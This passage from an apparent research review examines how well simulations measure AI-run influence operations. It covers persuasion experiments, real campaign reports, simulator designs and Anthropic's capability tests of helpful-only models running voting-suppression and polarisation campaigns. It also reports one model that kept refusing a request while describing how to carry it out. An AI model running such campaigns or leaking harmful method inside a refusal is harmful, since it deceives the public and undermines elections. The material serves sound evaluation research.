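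Researchers could repeat these experiments on simulated users and check whether the same differences appear. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, so a simulation in which personalised posts are far more effective than generic ones would contradict this result. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while some psychological techniques, such as reframing an argument in moral terms, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. If the order of effectiveness is different in a simulation, it would be a poor guide to which campaign is most dangerous.

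Newer experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a policy by text with either a language model or a human. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
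| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The two figures in each row add up to the AI's own effect, which is about 12.9 points whichever humans it competes against. The AI's lead shrinks from row to row only because the humans get better. The 12.9 points is the right figure to compare with a simulated campaign effect, because a campaign adds messages that people would otherwise not have seen.

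*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, this is a lead of half a point, with a plausible range from 1.2 points in favour of humans to 2.3 in favour of AI. The difference would be zero whether both kinds of message moved readers by 7 points or neither moved them at all, so the meta-analysis can't show whether an AI-generated campaign would have a large effect or none.

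The 12 results behind the average also vary a lot. About three quarters of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, and the models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hölbling and colleagues finished their search in May 2025, before the experiments with elite debaters.

The AI's lead over the debaters depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points. Social media posts are usually short, so the 12.9-point figure probably overstates how much a typical AI-written post would move opinions.

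The AI also influenced behaviour, raising more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on YouTube recommendations, explains why this matters. Assigning people to watch something shows what would happen if the whole population had to watch it, but this has limited value where people mostly choose for themselves, as they do on social media.

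### From readers to a whole population

Most people on a platform will never read a given campaign's posts. If readers don't pass the message on, its average effect on the population is

share who have a post in their feed × share of those who read it × change in belief among readers.

Suppose a campaign reaches the feeds of 5% of users, 20% of those users read it, and the readers' opinions move by 2 points. The average effect across all users is 0.05 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.02 points. A persuasion experiment would measure the 2-point effect, while a survey of the whole platform would estimate the 0.02-point effect. A simulation might report either figure, depending on whether the researchers average over all agents or only those that read the campaign.

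A simulation can also produce the right average effect from the wrong components. If the campaign reached 20% of feeds and half of those users read it, but it moved readers by only 0.2 points, the average effect would again be 0.02. The two simulations would give different estimates of the benefit of making the posts more visible or more persuasive, so researchers should check reach, attention and persuasion separately.

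### Evidence from real campaigns

Researchers know much more about what real campaigns publish than about whom they persuade. It helps to separate a campaign's output from its reach (how many people see it) and its engagement (what they do in response). The examples below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and from an earlier OpenAI report on an operation that ran a brand called Newstop Africa.

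| Quantity | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Output | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, from a network of roughly 70 fake news sites | Whether anyone read them |
| Reach | About 255,000 views of 50 YouTube videos | Whether the viewers paid attention |
| Engagement | 5,855 likes for 56 TikTok videos | Whether people who liked the videos already agreed with them |
| Changed belief | No figure in either case | Whether the campaign persuaded anyone |

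AI directly increases output, but not necessarily the other quantities. Most of the 8,913 articles drew little observable engagement, even though the network had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. The YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views each, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or the media had cited them.

A post's reach seems to depend more on the account that posts it than on who or what wrote it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven tweets that a Russian-linked operator generated with a single prompt. Six appeared on different X accounts. One received over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views from an account with 827. Researchers usually set the follower counts of a simulated campaign's accounts, so they may largely determine its reach before the run starts.

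Even view counts can mislead, because some operations fake them. Anthropic describes a commercial platform with about a thousand fake accounts. Its operators could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. A simulation calibrated to such figures would count fake views as real ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how widely content spreads. Anthropic put the network of 70 sites in Category Two and a Russian operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic in Category Four. OpenAI put the International Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three, although its posts typically received few views. A high rating doesn't show that a campaign changed anyone's mind. Anthropic also found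 that campaigns reached the most real people through state media, including radio and television, which a simulation of social media alone would leave out.

These reports can't provide an average effect for all campaigns because they cover only operations that the companies discovered. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable rather than typical, and it stopped several before they could build an audience.

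Measuring changes in belief requires data on individuals. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 election campaign and combined their answers with data on the accounts they followed. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to posts from Russian influence accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. The team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

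This is some of the best evidence on a real campaign, but users weren't randomly assigned to see the posts, so hidden differences between them could have masked an effect. The campaign also predates modern language models. A simulation of it should still reproduce the concentration of exposure, because a campaign seen mostly by people who already agree with it can persuade few people.

Wack and colleagues (2025), in *PNAS Nexus*, studied a Russian-linked propaganda site that had started using generative AI. After it did, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment its articles were about as persuasive as before. Like the meta-analysis, the experiment compares two ways of writing propaganda, so it doesn't measure how much the site changed its readers' beliefs.

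### How many people a trial would need

Small effects are hard to measure even in a randomised trial. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here *n* is the number of people needed in each group and *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With these values, *n* is about 15.7 / d². The table assumes that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

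| Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a 100-point scale | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 points | About 390 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 points | About 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 points | About 39,200 |
| 0.0008 | 0.02 points | About 24.5 million |

The last row is the campaign from the earlier example, which moved its readers by 2 points but reached only 1% of the population. If researchers could identify likely readers in advance and randomise only them, the effect would be 0.08 standard deviations and they would need about 2,450 people per group. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed, so a trial must be much larger when few of its participants see the campaign.

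Asking people's opinions before the campaign also reduces the number of participants needed. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts that number by 64%, from 6,300 to about 2,300 for an effect of 0.05. But people influence one another on a social network, so researchers may have to assign whole communities to see the campaign or not. This roughly doubles the number needed if each community has 100 people and opinions within it have a correlation of only 0.01.

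By the same formula, a comparison between two groups of 750 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. Eady and colleagues used a different analysis that includes people's earlier answers, but a survey of about 1,500 people is still too small to rule out every effect that might matter in a close election.

The size of a real trial is limited, but researchers can add agents and runs to a simulation until they have measured even a tiny simulated effect precisely. This precision can give a false impression of accuracy. If a simulation predicts an effect of 0.02 standard deviations and a trial with 6,300 people per group finds no significant effect, the result is compatible with both the prediction and no effect. The trial would be more useful for rejecting a simulation that predicted an effect of 0.2.

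### A simulated news feed and a human experiment

Simulations are easier to compare with people when the intervention is harmless and has a large effect. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares the two for changes that put more news into people's feeds. The researchers generated 15,000 agents running on GPT-4o mini, each with a name, age, gender and level of education, and analysed 13,835 of them.

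At each of the simulation's 20 steps, an agent received 40 real posts from X, newest first, and could like, comment on or repost any of them or follow their authors. It remembered its last five steps. About 10% of the posts in an ordinary feed were political, and very few came from the 35 reputable news outlets the researchers had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned each agent to an ordinary feed or to one of four altered ones, in which news posts replaced other posts.

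| Change to the feed | News actions per agent per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, apparently posted by celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

For a human comparison, the researchers used a 2024 field experiment in which Yu, Haroon and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. People in the treatment group watched about one more news video per active day than those in the control group. This figure can't be compared directly with actions per step, because a day on YouTube involves far more content than one simulated feed.

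The researchers instead divided each effect by its dose. The dose is the increase in news as a share of the feed, and the effect is the increase in news as a share of what people watched or agents engaged with. Both are in percentage points.

| | YouTube users | Agents with two added posts | Agents with four added posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 11.99 | 4.93 | 9.86 |
| Effect | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
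| Effect divided by dose | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

### How much the agreement supports

An agent that chooses posts at random is a useful baseline for judging how close the ratios are. If the share of news in its feed rises by 5 points, the share of news in its actions also rises by 5 points, so its ratio is 1.0. With four added posts, the simulation's ratio of 1.11 is closer to this baseline than to the human ratio of 1.36. The simulation's skill score relative to the baseline, where 1 is perfect, is 0.92 with two added posts but only 0.31 with four.

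The four-post comparison is probably fairer, because its dose is closer to the human one. Going from two added posts to four increased the effect by only 0.90 points per extra point of dose. If that rate continued up to the human dose, the simulated effect would be about 12.9 points, compared with 16.3 for people. Dividing the effect by the dose works well only if the effect grows in proportion to the dose, which it didn't in this simulation.

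The human ratio also depends on how the dose is measured. Yu and colleagues reported that news recommendations differed by about 8.7 points between their groups, which would give a ratio of 1.87. The simulation's researchers recalculated the dose as 11.99 from the same data so that it covered the same users and period as the effect. This is sensible, but it changes the human ratio by more than the difference between any two of the three ratios in the table.

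Another possible problem is that the researchers dropped agents that took no action in any step. If the five groups started at equal size, this removed about 18% of the control group but only 4–6% of each of the others. The changes to the feed may therefore have affected which agents remained in the analysis, making the groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

The agreement suggests that adding news shifts these agents' attention in the right direction and by a plausible amount. It is also a more relevant test than matching everyday traffic because it compares responses to an intervention. But watching a YouTube video is a different behaviour from liking or reposting a tweet. YouTube also adapts its recommendations to what people watch, while the simulated feeds ignored agents' earlier choices. The human result was available before the researchers ran the simulation.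 They suggest that publishing the simulation's predictions before running the human experiment would be a stronger test.

The study has no human comparison for celebrity posts or for moving news up the feed. The two ratios for added posts come from the same intervention at different doses, so they count as validation of one type of intervention.

### Why moving posts to the top had such a large effect

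Moving two news posts to the first and third positions in the feed increased news as a share of actions by almost 40 percentage points, although the feed contained the same amount of news as when two posts appeared in random positions. The ratio of effect to dose was about 8, compared with 1.33 for random positions.

The agents engaged mostly with posts at the top of the feed. In the ordinary feed, they engaged with 85% of the posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in 11th place or lower. The top three places received 70% of all actions. News had no advantage in first place, where news posts received 0.94 actions on average and ordinary posts 0.99. Almost anything the researchers put in first place would probably have seemed very effective.

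Like the agents, people engage more with posts near the top of a feed, but they scroll and can stop at any point. Each agent received all 40 posts as one block of text, along with its memory of earlier feeds, and chose all its actions at once. Language models tend to use information in some parts of a long input better than in others, so the agents' strong preference for the top may come from how the model processes a long prompt. The researchers warn against taking the size of the effect literally.

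They propose separating a post's rank in the feed from its position in the prompt. For example, each post could carry a label giving its place on the screen, while the program shuffles the order in which the model reads the posts. If engagement followed the reading order, the prompt order would be causing the effect. If it followed the labels, human data would still be needed to check the effect's size, since the model might only be imitating what it has read about feeds. Another option is to show the agent one post at a time and let it decide whether to continue.

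This problem could seriously distort a test of an influence operation. If the newest posts come first, a simulated campaign that publishes just before the agents check their feeds will get most of their attention, however weak its message. A defence that moves the campaign's posts down ten places will seem to stop it almost completely. If the length of the prompt causes these results, they are weak evidence of how people would respond.

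### From added news to a covert political campaign

The news-feed study tests how agents choose among posts, which is only part of how a campaign works. It didn't measure its agents' beliefs, let them write posts or show them how other agents reacted, so it can't show whether simulated users would change their minds or pass a message on to others. To apply its result to covert campaigns, researchers would need to measure beliefs in a human experiment and find evidence that simulated users respond realistically to the concealed sources, repetition and apparent agreement among accounts that such campaigns use.

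The content would have to be comparable too. The added posts came from reputable news outlets, and language models tend to favor accurate information regardless of persona. As the researchers note, this may have inflated the agents' engagement with news. The same bias could make a simulated audience too resistant to false claims, so a simulation might overestimate the effect of adding news and underestimate the effect of adding disinformation. Applying a correction based on the news experiment to disinformation would then make that underestimate worse.

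Exposure should also fall within the range researchers have tested. Adding two or four posts to every feed of 40 is heavy exposure compared with most campaigns, which many users never see. The effect per added post changed between two posts and four, so there is little reason to assume it would stay the same at one post in a thousand.

Researchers could do some of this without deceiving the public. Volunteers could agree to have their feeds altered for several weeks without being told how. The researchers could add political posts from fictional accounts at random, measure beliefs before and after, and explain everything at the end. People who know they are in an experiment may read more suspiciously than usual, so the result might understate the effect of a well-hidden campaign, but it would still be much better evidence of that effect than likes on news posts.

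Researchers would need to compare simulated and real effects for several different interventions, including some that barely affect people, to learn how much the simulation's errors vary. Suppose that in five such tests the simulated effect was 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 and 4.0 times the real one. If the simulation then predicted that a new campaign would move opinions by 2 points, and its error fell within the same range, the real effect would be between 0.5 and 2.5 points. Researchers can't estimate that range if they have validated the simulation on only one type of intervention.

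## What current simulated tests of influence operations measure

Several research teams and the AI company Anthropic run simulated influence operations. Nobody has compared a campaign's effect in the four test environments below with its effect on real people. That comparison isn't necessary for some of the scores, which measure the operators' work or the reach of their posts.

| Test environment | What it simulates | What its builders score | Real data behind it |
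|---|---|---|---|
| SimSoM (Truong and colleagues) | Accounts that share messages by a formula | Quality of the messages that authentic accounts see | Twitter follow graph and reshare counts |
| 50-agent study (Orlando and colleagues) | 10 operators and 40 ordinary users, all language-model agents | Coordination among operators and spread of a hashtag | Profiles of Twitter users from 2020 |
| IO Factory (Olejnik and colleagues) | 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators | Change in civilians' numerical attitudes | None so far |
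| Influence-campaign tests (Anthropic) | A platform on which an AI model runs a campaign | How much of the campaign the model carries out | Obstacles inspired by real platforms' defences |

### SimSoM measures what fills people's feeds

Truong and colleagues scored each manipulation tactic in SimSoM, the oldest of the four, by how much it lowered the average quality of the messages that authentic agents saw.

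In SimSoM, this score measures exposure to the campaign. This is easiest to see if the campaign's messages have a quality of zero and the quality of all other messages stays the same. Suppose the average quality is 0.6 without a campaign. If campaign messages then make up 40% of what agents see, the average falls to (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36, which is 60% of its earlier level. The largest fall mentioned earlier, to less than half, would then mean that more than half of the messages in authentic agents' feeds came from the campaign.

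The Twitter data behind the model don't show how often people reshare posts from inauthentic accounts, so the sharing formula determines that rate in the simulation. A comparison between two tactics is probably more reliable than the estimated size of either one's effect, since errors in the formula affect both estimates. The exception is a tactic that works through the formula, such as making posts more appealing.

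Later simulations gave agents opinions. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, connected language-model agents to a server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The agents also had simulated offline lives. In a demonstration, the team tracked agents' political positions and showed that partisan manipulation could affect the result of a simulated election. This shows that the simulator can represent such an effect, but not how large the effect would be among real voters.

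### Ten operators and forty ordinary users

Orlando and colleagues mainly studied how AI operators work together. They ran all 50 agents on one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the ordinary agents shared the campaign's political views, and half opposed them. In each of 50 steps, an agent could see up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts chosen at random.

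The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only their goal, to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five steps and agreed on a strategy. The table shows averages over three runs of each condition.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
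| Operators' reshares that were of other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of the operators' network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The first three rows are direct observations of how the AI operators behave, so they don't depend on whether the ordinary agents are realistic. Even when operators didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their reshares went to one another, although other operators made up only 9 of the 49 accounts (18%) that each could reshare. Their posts promoted the same candidate and hashtag, which probably made teammates easy to recognise.

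Coordination may have been similar in the second and third conditions because it had little room to increase. Ten operators can form 90 one-way links, and at a density of 0.89 they had already formed about 80, so a shared strategy could hardly have raised the figure. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The prompts for the first and second conditions may also have differed in more than the list of teammates. The main text says that operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the second prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase between these conditions may therefore have come from telling the agents to coordinate.

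The last three rows depend on the simulated audience, and the evidence for them is weaker. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose by 12 percentage points between the first condition and the third, but its standard deviation across the three runs of the first condition was 19 points. This share also appears to include the operators' own posts. If everyone posted equally often and operators always used the hashtag, their posts would make up 20% of all posts. The share among ordinary agents would be (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 28%, in the first condition and 43% in the third.

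Ordinary agents also adopted the hashtag quickly. Among those who shared the campaign's views, more than 80% had used or reshared it by the time they had seen ten operator posts containing it. Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean endorsing the campaign. The program also influenced how active the agents were. The language model wrote the content, but a random draw with a threshold of 0.5 governed which actions the agents took.

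The study includes no direct comparison with figures from a real campaign. Cascade size is one rough check. The operators' posts produced cascades averaging 3.8 to 4.6 posts, while the average on Twitter in Goel and colleagues' data was 1.3. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Orlando and colleagues count comments as well as reshares, and a campaign's operators share one another's posts. But the gap is a reason not to treat the simulated spread as a forecast.

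Orlando and colleagues conclude that AI agents can, without human guidance, reproduce coordination strategies typical of real influence operations. They took their measures from research on real campaigns, so they claim that the same kinds of behaviour appear, not that they appear at the same rates. They plan to use data from verified operations in later work.

### How IO Factory changes an attitude

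In IO Factory, a civilian's attitude, such as trust in public institutions, is a number from 0 to 10. The fixed rule that turns the automated judge's rating of a post into a change in that number is

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The program then adds Δ to the old value and cuts off anything below 0 or above 10. The example values below are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
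| p | How persuasive the post is | Judge | 0.6 |
| τ | How much the civilian trusts the post's source | Civilian's current state | 0.5 |
| u | How readily this civilian changes | Civilian's settings | 1 |
| r | Reduction for seeing the same post again | Fixed formula | 1 |
| λ | Update rate for this attitude | Researchers | 0.1 |
| d | Whether the post pushes the attitude up or down | Judge | 1 |
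| γ | How confident the judge is | Judge | 0.8 |

The change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024, so a civilian at 5 moves to 5.024. If the researchers set the update rate to 0.2 instead of 0.1, the civilian moves by 0.048, and the campaign becomes twice as effective even though the post, the civilian and the platform are unchanged.

A human experiment could provide a value for the update rate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word AI-written message moved readers by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, which would be 0.7 on the scale used here. With the other values in the table, reproducing that shift would require an update rate of 0.7 / 0.24, or about 2.9, which is 29 times the value in the example. Even that rate might be wrong for a social media feed, where people often scroll past a post without reading it properly.

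The rule for repetition also affects the total change. The factor r starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant proportion each time the civilian sees the same post, until it reaches a minimum. Suppose a civilian sees the example post ten times and the minimum is 0.1. If r halves each time, the total change is 0.059. If it falls by only 10% each time, the total is 0.156. Ten different posts with the same ratings would produce a change of 0.24, because r applies only to repeats. Varied posts will therefore have more influence than repeated ones in a simulation with this rule, whether or not they do with real audiences.

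Olejnik and colleagues put these assumptions in a formula so that other researchers can see and change them. The judge's ratings are harder to inspect. Olejnik and colleagues say these ratings are not ground truth and recommend comparing them with human ratings.

### Thirteen pairs of simulated runs

Olejnik and colleagues call the difference between matched runs with and without operators the directional lift:

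lift = q × [(final average − initial average, with campaign) − (final average − initial average, without campaign)]

The averages cover civilians only. The value of q is 1 if the campaign tries to raise the attitude and −1 if it tries to lower it, so a positive lift always means movement in the campaign's favour. Suppose average trust in institutions falls from 5.0 to 4.5 with a hostile campaign and from 5.0 to 4.8 without one. The lift is −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2) = 0.3.

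The team tested one campaign to increase support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and another to reduce trust in public institutions. For each campaign, it ran 13 matched pairs with 10,000 civilians per run, and added 1,000 operators to one run in each pair. The team also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that the system works at that scale.

| Attitude | Lift on the 0–10 scale | Exposures the judge rated | Share that changed the attitude | Changes per civilian |
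|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | 0.132 | 495,000 | 29.3% | 15 |
| Trust in Russia | 0.130 | 495,000 | 33.5% | 17 |
| Trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 597,000 | 90.4% | 54 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 10,000 civilians. It helps explain why the third lift is the largest. Public institutions are a broad subject, so the formula could change that attitude far more often. By the end of the runs, 42.6% of the civilian posts the team analysed were about public institutions, compared with 2.9% about Russia and 1.0% about eating insects. The second campaign could also concentrate on a single target. The larger lift therefore doesn't show that trust in institutions is easier to shift than trust in Russia.

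All three lifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Olejnik and colleagues correctly based this test on the 13 pairs of runs instead of treating thousands of interacting civilians as independent. But the test only shows that the simulator reliably produces an effect under its own rules. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the difference within every pair, as long as few civilians reached the ends of the scale and their new attitudes didn't alter what they posted. The lifts would rise to about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.67, and exact doubling would leave the p-values unchanged.

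On a 100-point scale, the reported lifts would be 1.3 to 3.4 points. These figures look plausible compared with results from persuasion experiments, but a different update rate could have made them ten times larger or smaller. The campaign's reach also depended on the set-up, which had one operator for every ten civilians. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction involving an operator. By contrast, exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election was concentrated among a small fraction of users.

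In the main runs, one language model, Gemma 4 31B, planned the campaign, wrote the posts, played the civilians and judged how persuasive the posts were. If the model overrates its own style of argument, p will be too high throughout. Olejnik and colleagues note that they haven't established whether the agents would behave similarly with other models, and recommend testing this routinely.

Olejnik and colleagues claim that IO Factory can run a whole campaign and trace a change in attitudes back to the posts that caused it, not that the lifts estimate real-world persuasion. The tracing shows, for instance, that most of the first campaign's effect came when it started publishing, while most of the second's came later, as operators amplified their material. Researchers can also use IO Factory to find out which assumptions matter most and therefore most need human data.

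### Anthropic's tests of autonomous campaigns

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests whether a model could run an influence operation by itself and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview, which had to run a campaign on a mocked-up social media platform where it faced moderation and opposition from other users. In one scenario, a user directs the model to discourage people from voting for a candidate. In the other, the model has to inflame social and political divisions.

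Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, which had received less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not mask its capabilities. Each scenario had 70 success criteria. This version met an average of 59.5% of them in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, met 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview would still need substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign, and says that independent evaluators obtained consistent results.

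Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a later, harder version of the test. The platform is more realistic, the model can read replies to its posts, and the user may change the campaign's objective partway through. The three difficulty levels differ in the size and length of the campaign. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each level, and Anthropic reports the median score at the hardest. The maximum score is 32 points, and scores can't be compared with the earlier percentages.

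| Helpful-only model | Voting scenario (out of 32) | Polarisation scenario (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic reported the score for Mythos 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed Opus 5.5 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 also covers influence campaigns.

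Anthropic's safety framework sets two thresholds for influence operations. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several skilled actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. For the second, it must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

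Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the second threshold, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model scored close to the maximum. A better model could gain only 2.5 more points in the voting scenario, so the test can no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Second, the campaign targeted simulated users played by Claude. Determining whether people come to trust an AI operator, or keep a new belief afterwards, requires evidence from real people.

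### When the audience doesn't need to be realistic

The two parts of Anthropic's second threshold need different evidence. A simulated platform can show how much human help a model needs to plan a campaign, keep its accounts running and recover when the platform bans some of them, even if the simulated users don't react realistically to its posts. Testing whether the model can change beliefs requires realistic reactions.

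A single score can combine the quality of a model's own work with the simulated audience's response. Suppose a test awards up to 24 points for the first and 8 for the second, and a model earns 21 and 6, for a total of 27. If a more realistic audience were harder to persuade and the model earned only 2 of those 8 points, its total would fall to 23, even though its own work was just as good. A four-point difference could matter, because Anthropic judged that Opus 5, with scores of 23.5 and 26, would need substantial human direction in a real campaign, while Mythos 5.1, with 29.5 and 28.5, reached the range for the second threshold. Reporting the two subtotals separately would show how much of a score depends on simulated reactions.

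The audience can also affect the score indirectly. In the newer version of Anthropic's test, the model can read replies and track how its posts perform, so the simulated users influence what it does next. If they're easy to please, the model may never have to change a failing plan, and if they're unusually hostile, it may abandon a plan that would have worked on people. A test of how the model adapts needs replies that pose roughly the same problems as real ones, which is easier to achieve than an accurate estimate of persuasion.

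The platform's defences need to be realistic in either case. Simulated defences may be weaker than real ones. In TeleTwin, for instance, detectors that worked on real Telegram data failed on simulated traffic. A model that keeps its campaign running against weak simulated moderation might therefore fail on a real platform. It is also possible that a campaign stopped in simulation would survive on a real platform.

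### Models with and without safety training

The fully trained models scored very differently. When Anthropic gave the two scenarios to the released version of Mythos Preview, it met almost none of the criteria because it generally refused from the start. Later models also refused. These low scores reflect the refusals and don't measure whether the models could run the campaign.

Both results are useful for assessing risk. The helpful-only score estimates what an operator could do with a model this capable if its safeguards failed or it never had any. The refusal rate is closer to what an operator would experience with the released model. Neither measurement requires a realistic audience, but the refusal rate depends on how realistic the requests are. The two scenarios are openly malicious, so a model can easily recognise them, whereas the operators who used ChatGPT to promote the International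 Burke Institute could ask for ordinary-looking posts about a think tank.

In another Anthropic test, the harmful purpose emerges more gradually, as simulated users make election-related requests that escalate over a conversation. Anthropic runs each of the 12 scenarios ten times. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat product, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of these conversations and Mythos 5.1 in 90%. On single harmful requests about elections, the figures were 100% and 99.67%. In one of the longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 kept declining a request but described in its refusals how someone could carry it out.

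Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 became worse at handling extended conversations about influence operations but better at handling those about biological weapons. The simulated users in these tests play the operator rather than the audience. To validate these simulated users, researchers would need to compare their requests with those of real operators, which AI companies can observe when they investigate misuse.

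## How much evidence each kind of claim requires

Researchers mostly agree that stronger claims need stronger evidence. A simulation can be good enough to suggest an idea but too inaccurate to predict what a campaign would do. Researchers disagree about which uses today's simulations can support, and about how soon better language models will make more uses possible.

### How studies check their simulations now

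Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which researchers tried to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. The table shows the main methods of validation. Some studies used more than one.

| Main method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern, without a numerical benchmark | 14 |
| Judgement by people or by a language model | 12 |
| Comparison with human-generated data | 12 |
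| Comparison with another model | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied on subjective checks alone, while about half made some objective comparison with outside evidence. Most reported a single run. When the agents are language models, resemblance to a known pattern is especially weak evidence of validity, because the model was probably trained on research describing the pattern and may be repeating it.

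Objective comparisons often tested the wrong thing. A study of how feed algorithms affect users needs evidence about how people share posts or respond to what they see. Showing that the agents write realistic posts does little to support such a study. Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard with three parts: the validation must test the outcome or mechanism the model is meant to inform, some of the evidence must come from people, and the results must hold across several runs.

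Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 prominent studies and found better practice in some respects. All but one had at least partly tested whether their results were sensitive to prompts, models or settings, and 18 claimed only qualitative patterns in group behaviour. These studies may have done better because Wu and colleagues chose papers that were highly cited or from leading conferences. Only 14 of the 21 studies compared their agents with human evidence. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do.

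Both reviews cover a small part of a fast-growing field. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

### What today's simulations could be good for

The optimistic case rests partly on how quickly accuracy has improved. Anthis and colleagues, in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, compare several models' predictions for the 70 survey experiments discussed earlier. Adjusted for measurement error, the correlation with real effects was −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.84 for forecasts by ordinary people. Another reason for optimism is that most studies have tried only a few of the available methods. In one of the more ambitious projects, researchers built 1,052 agents from long interviews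 with real people. The agents predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

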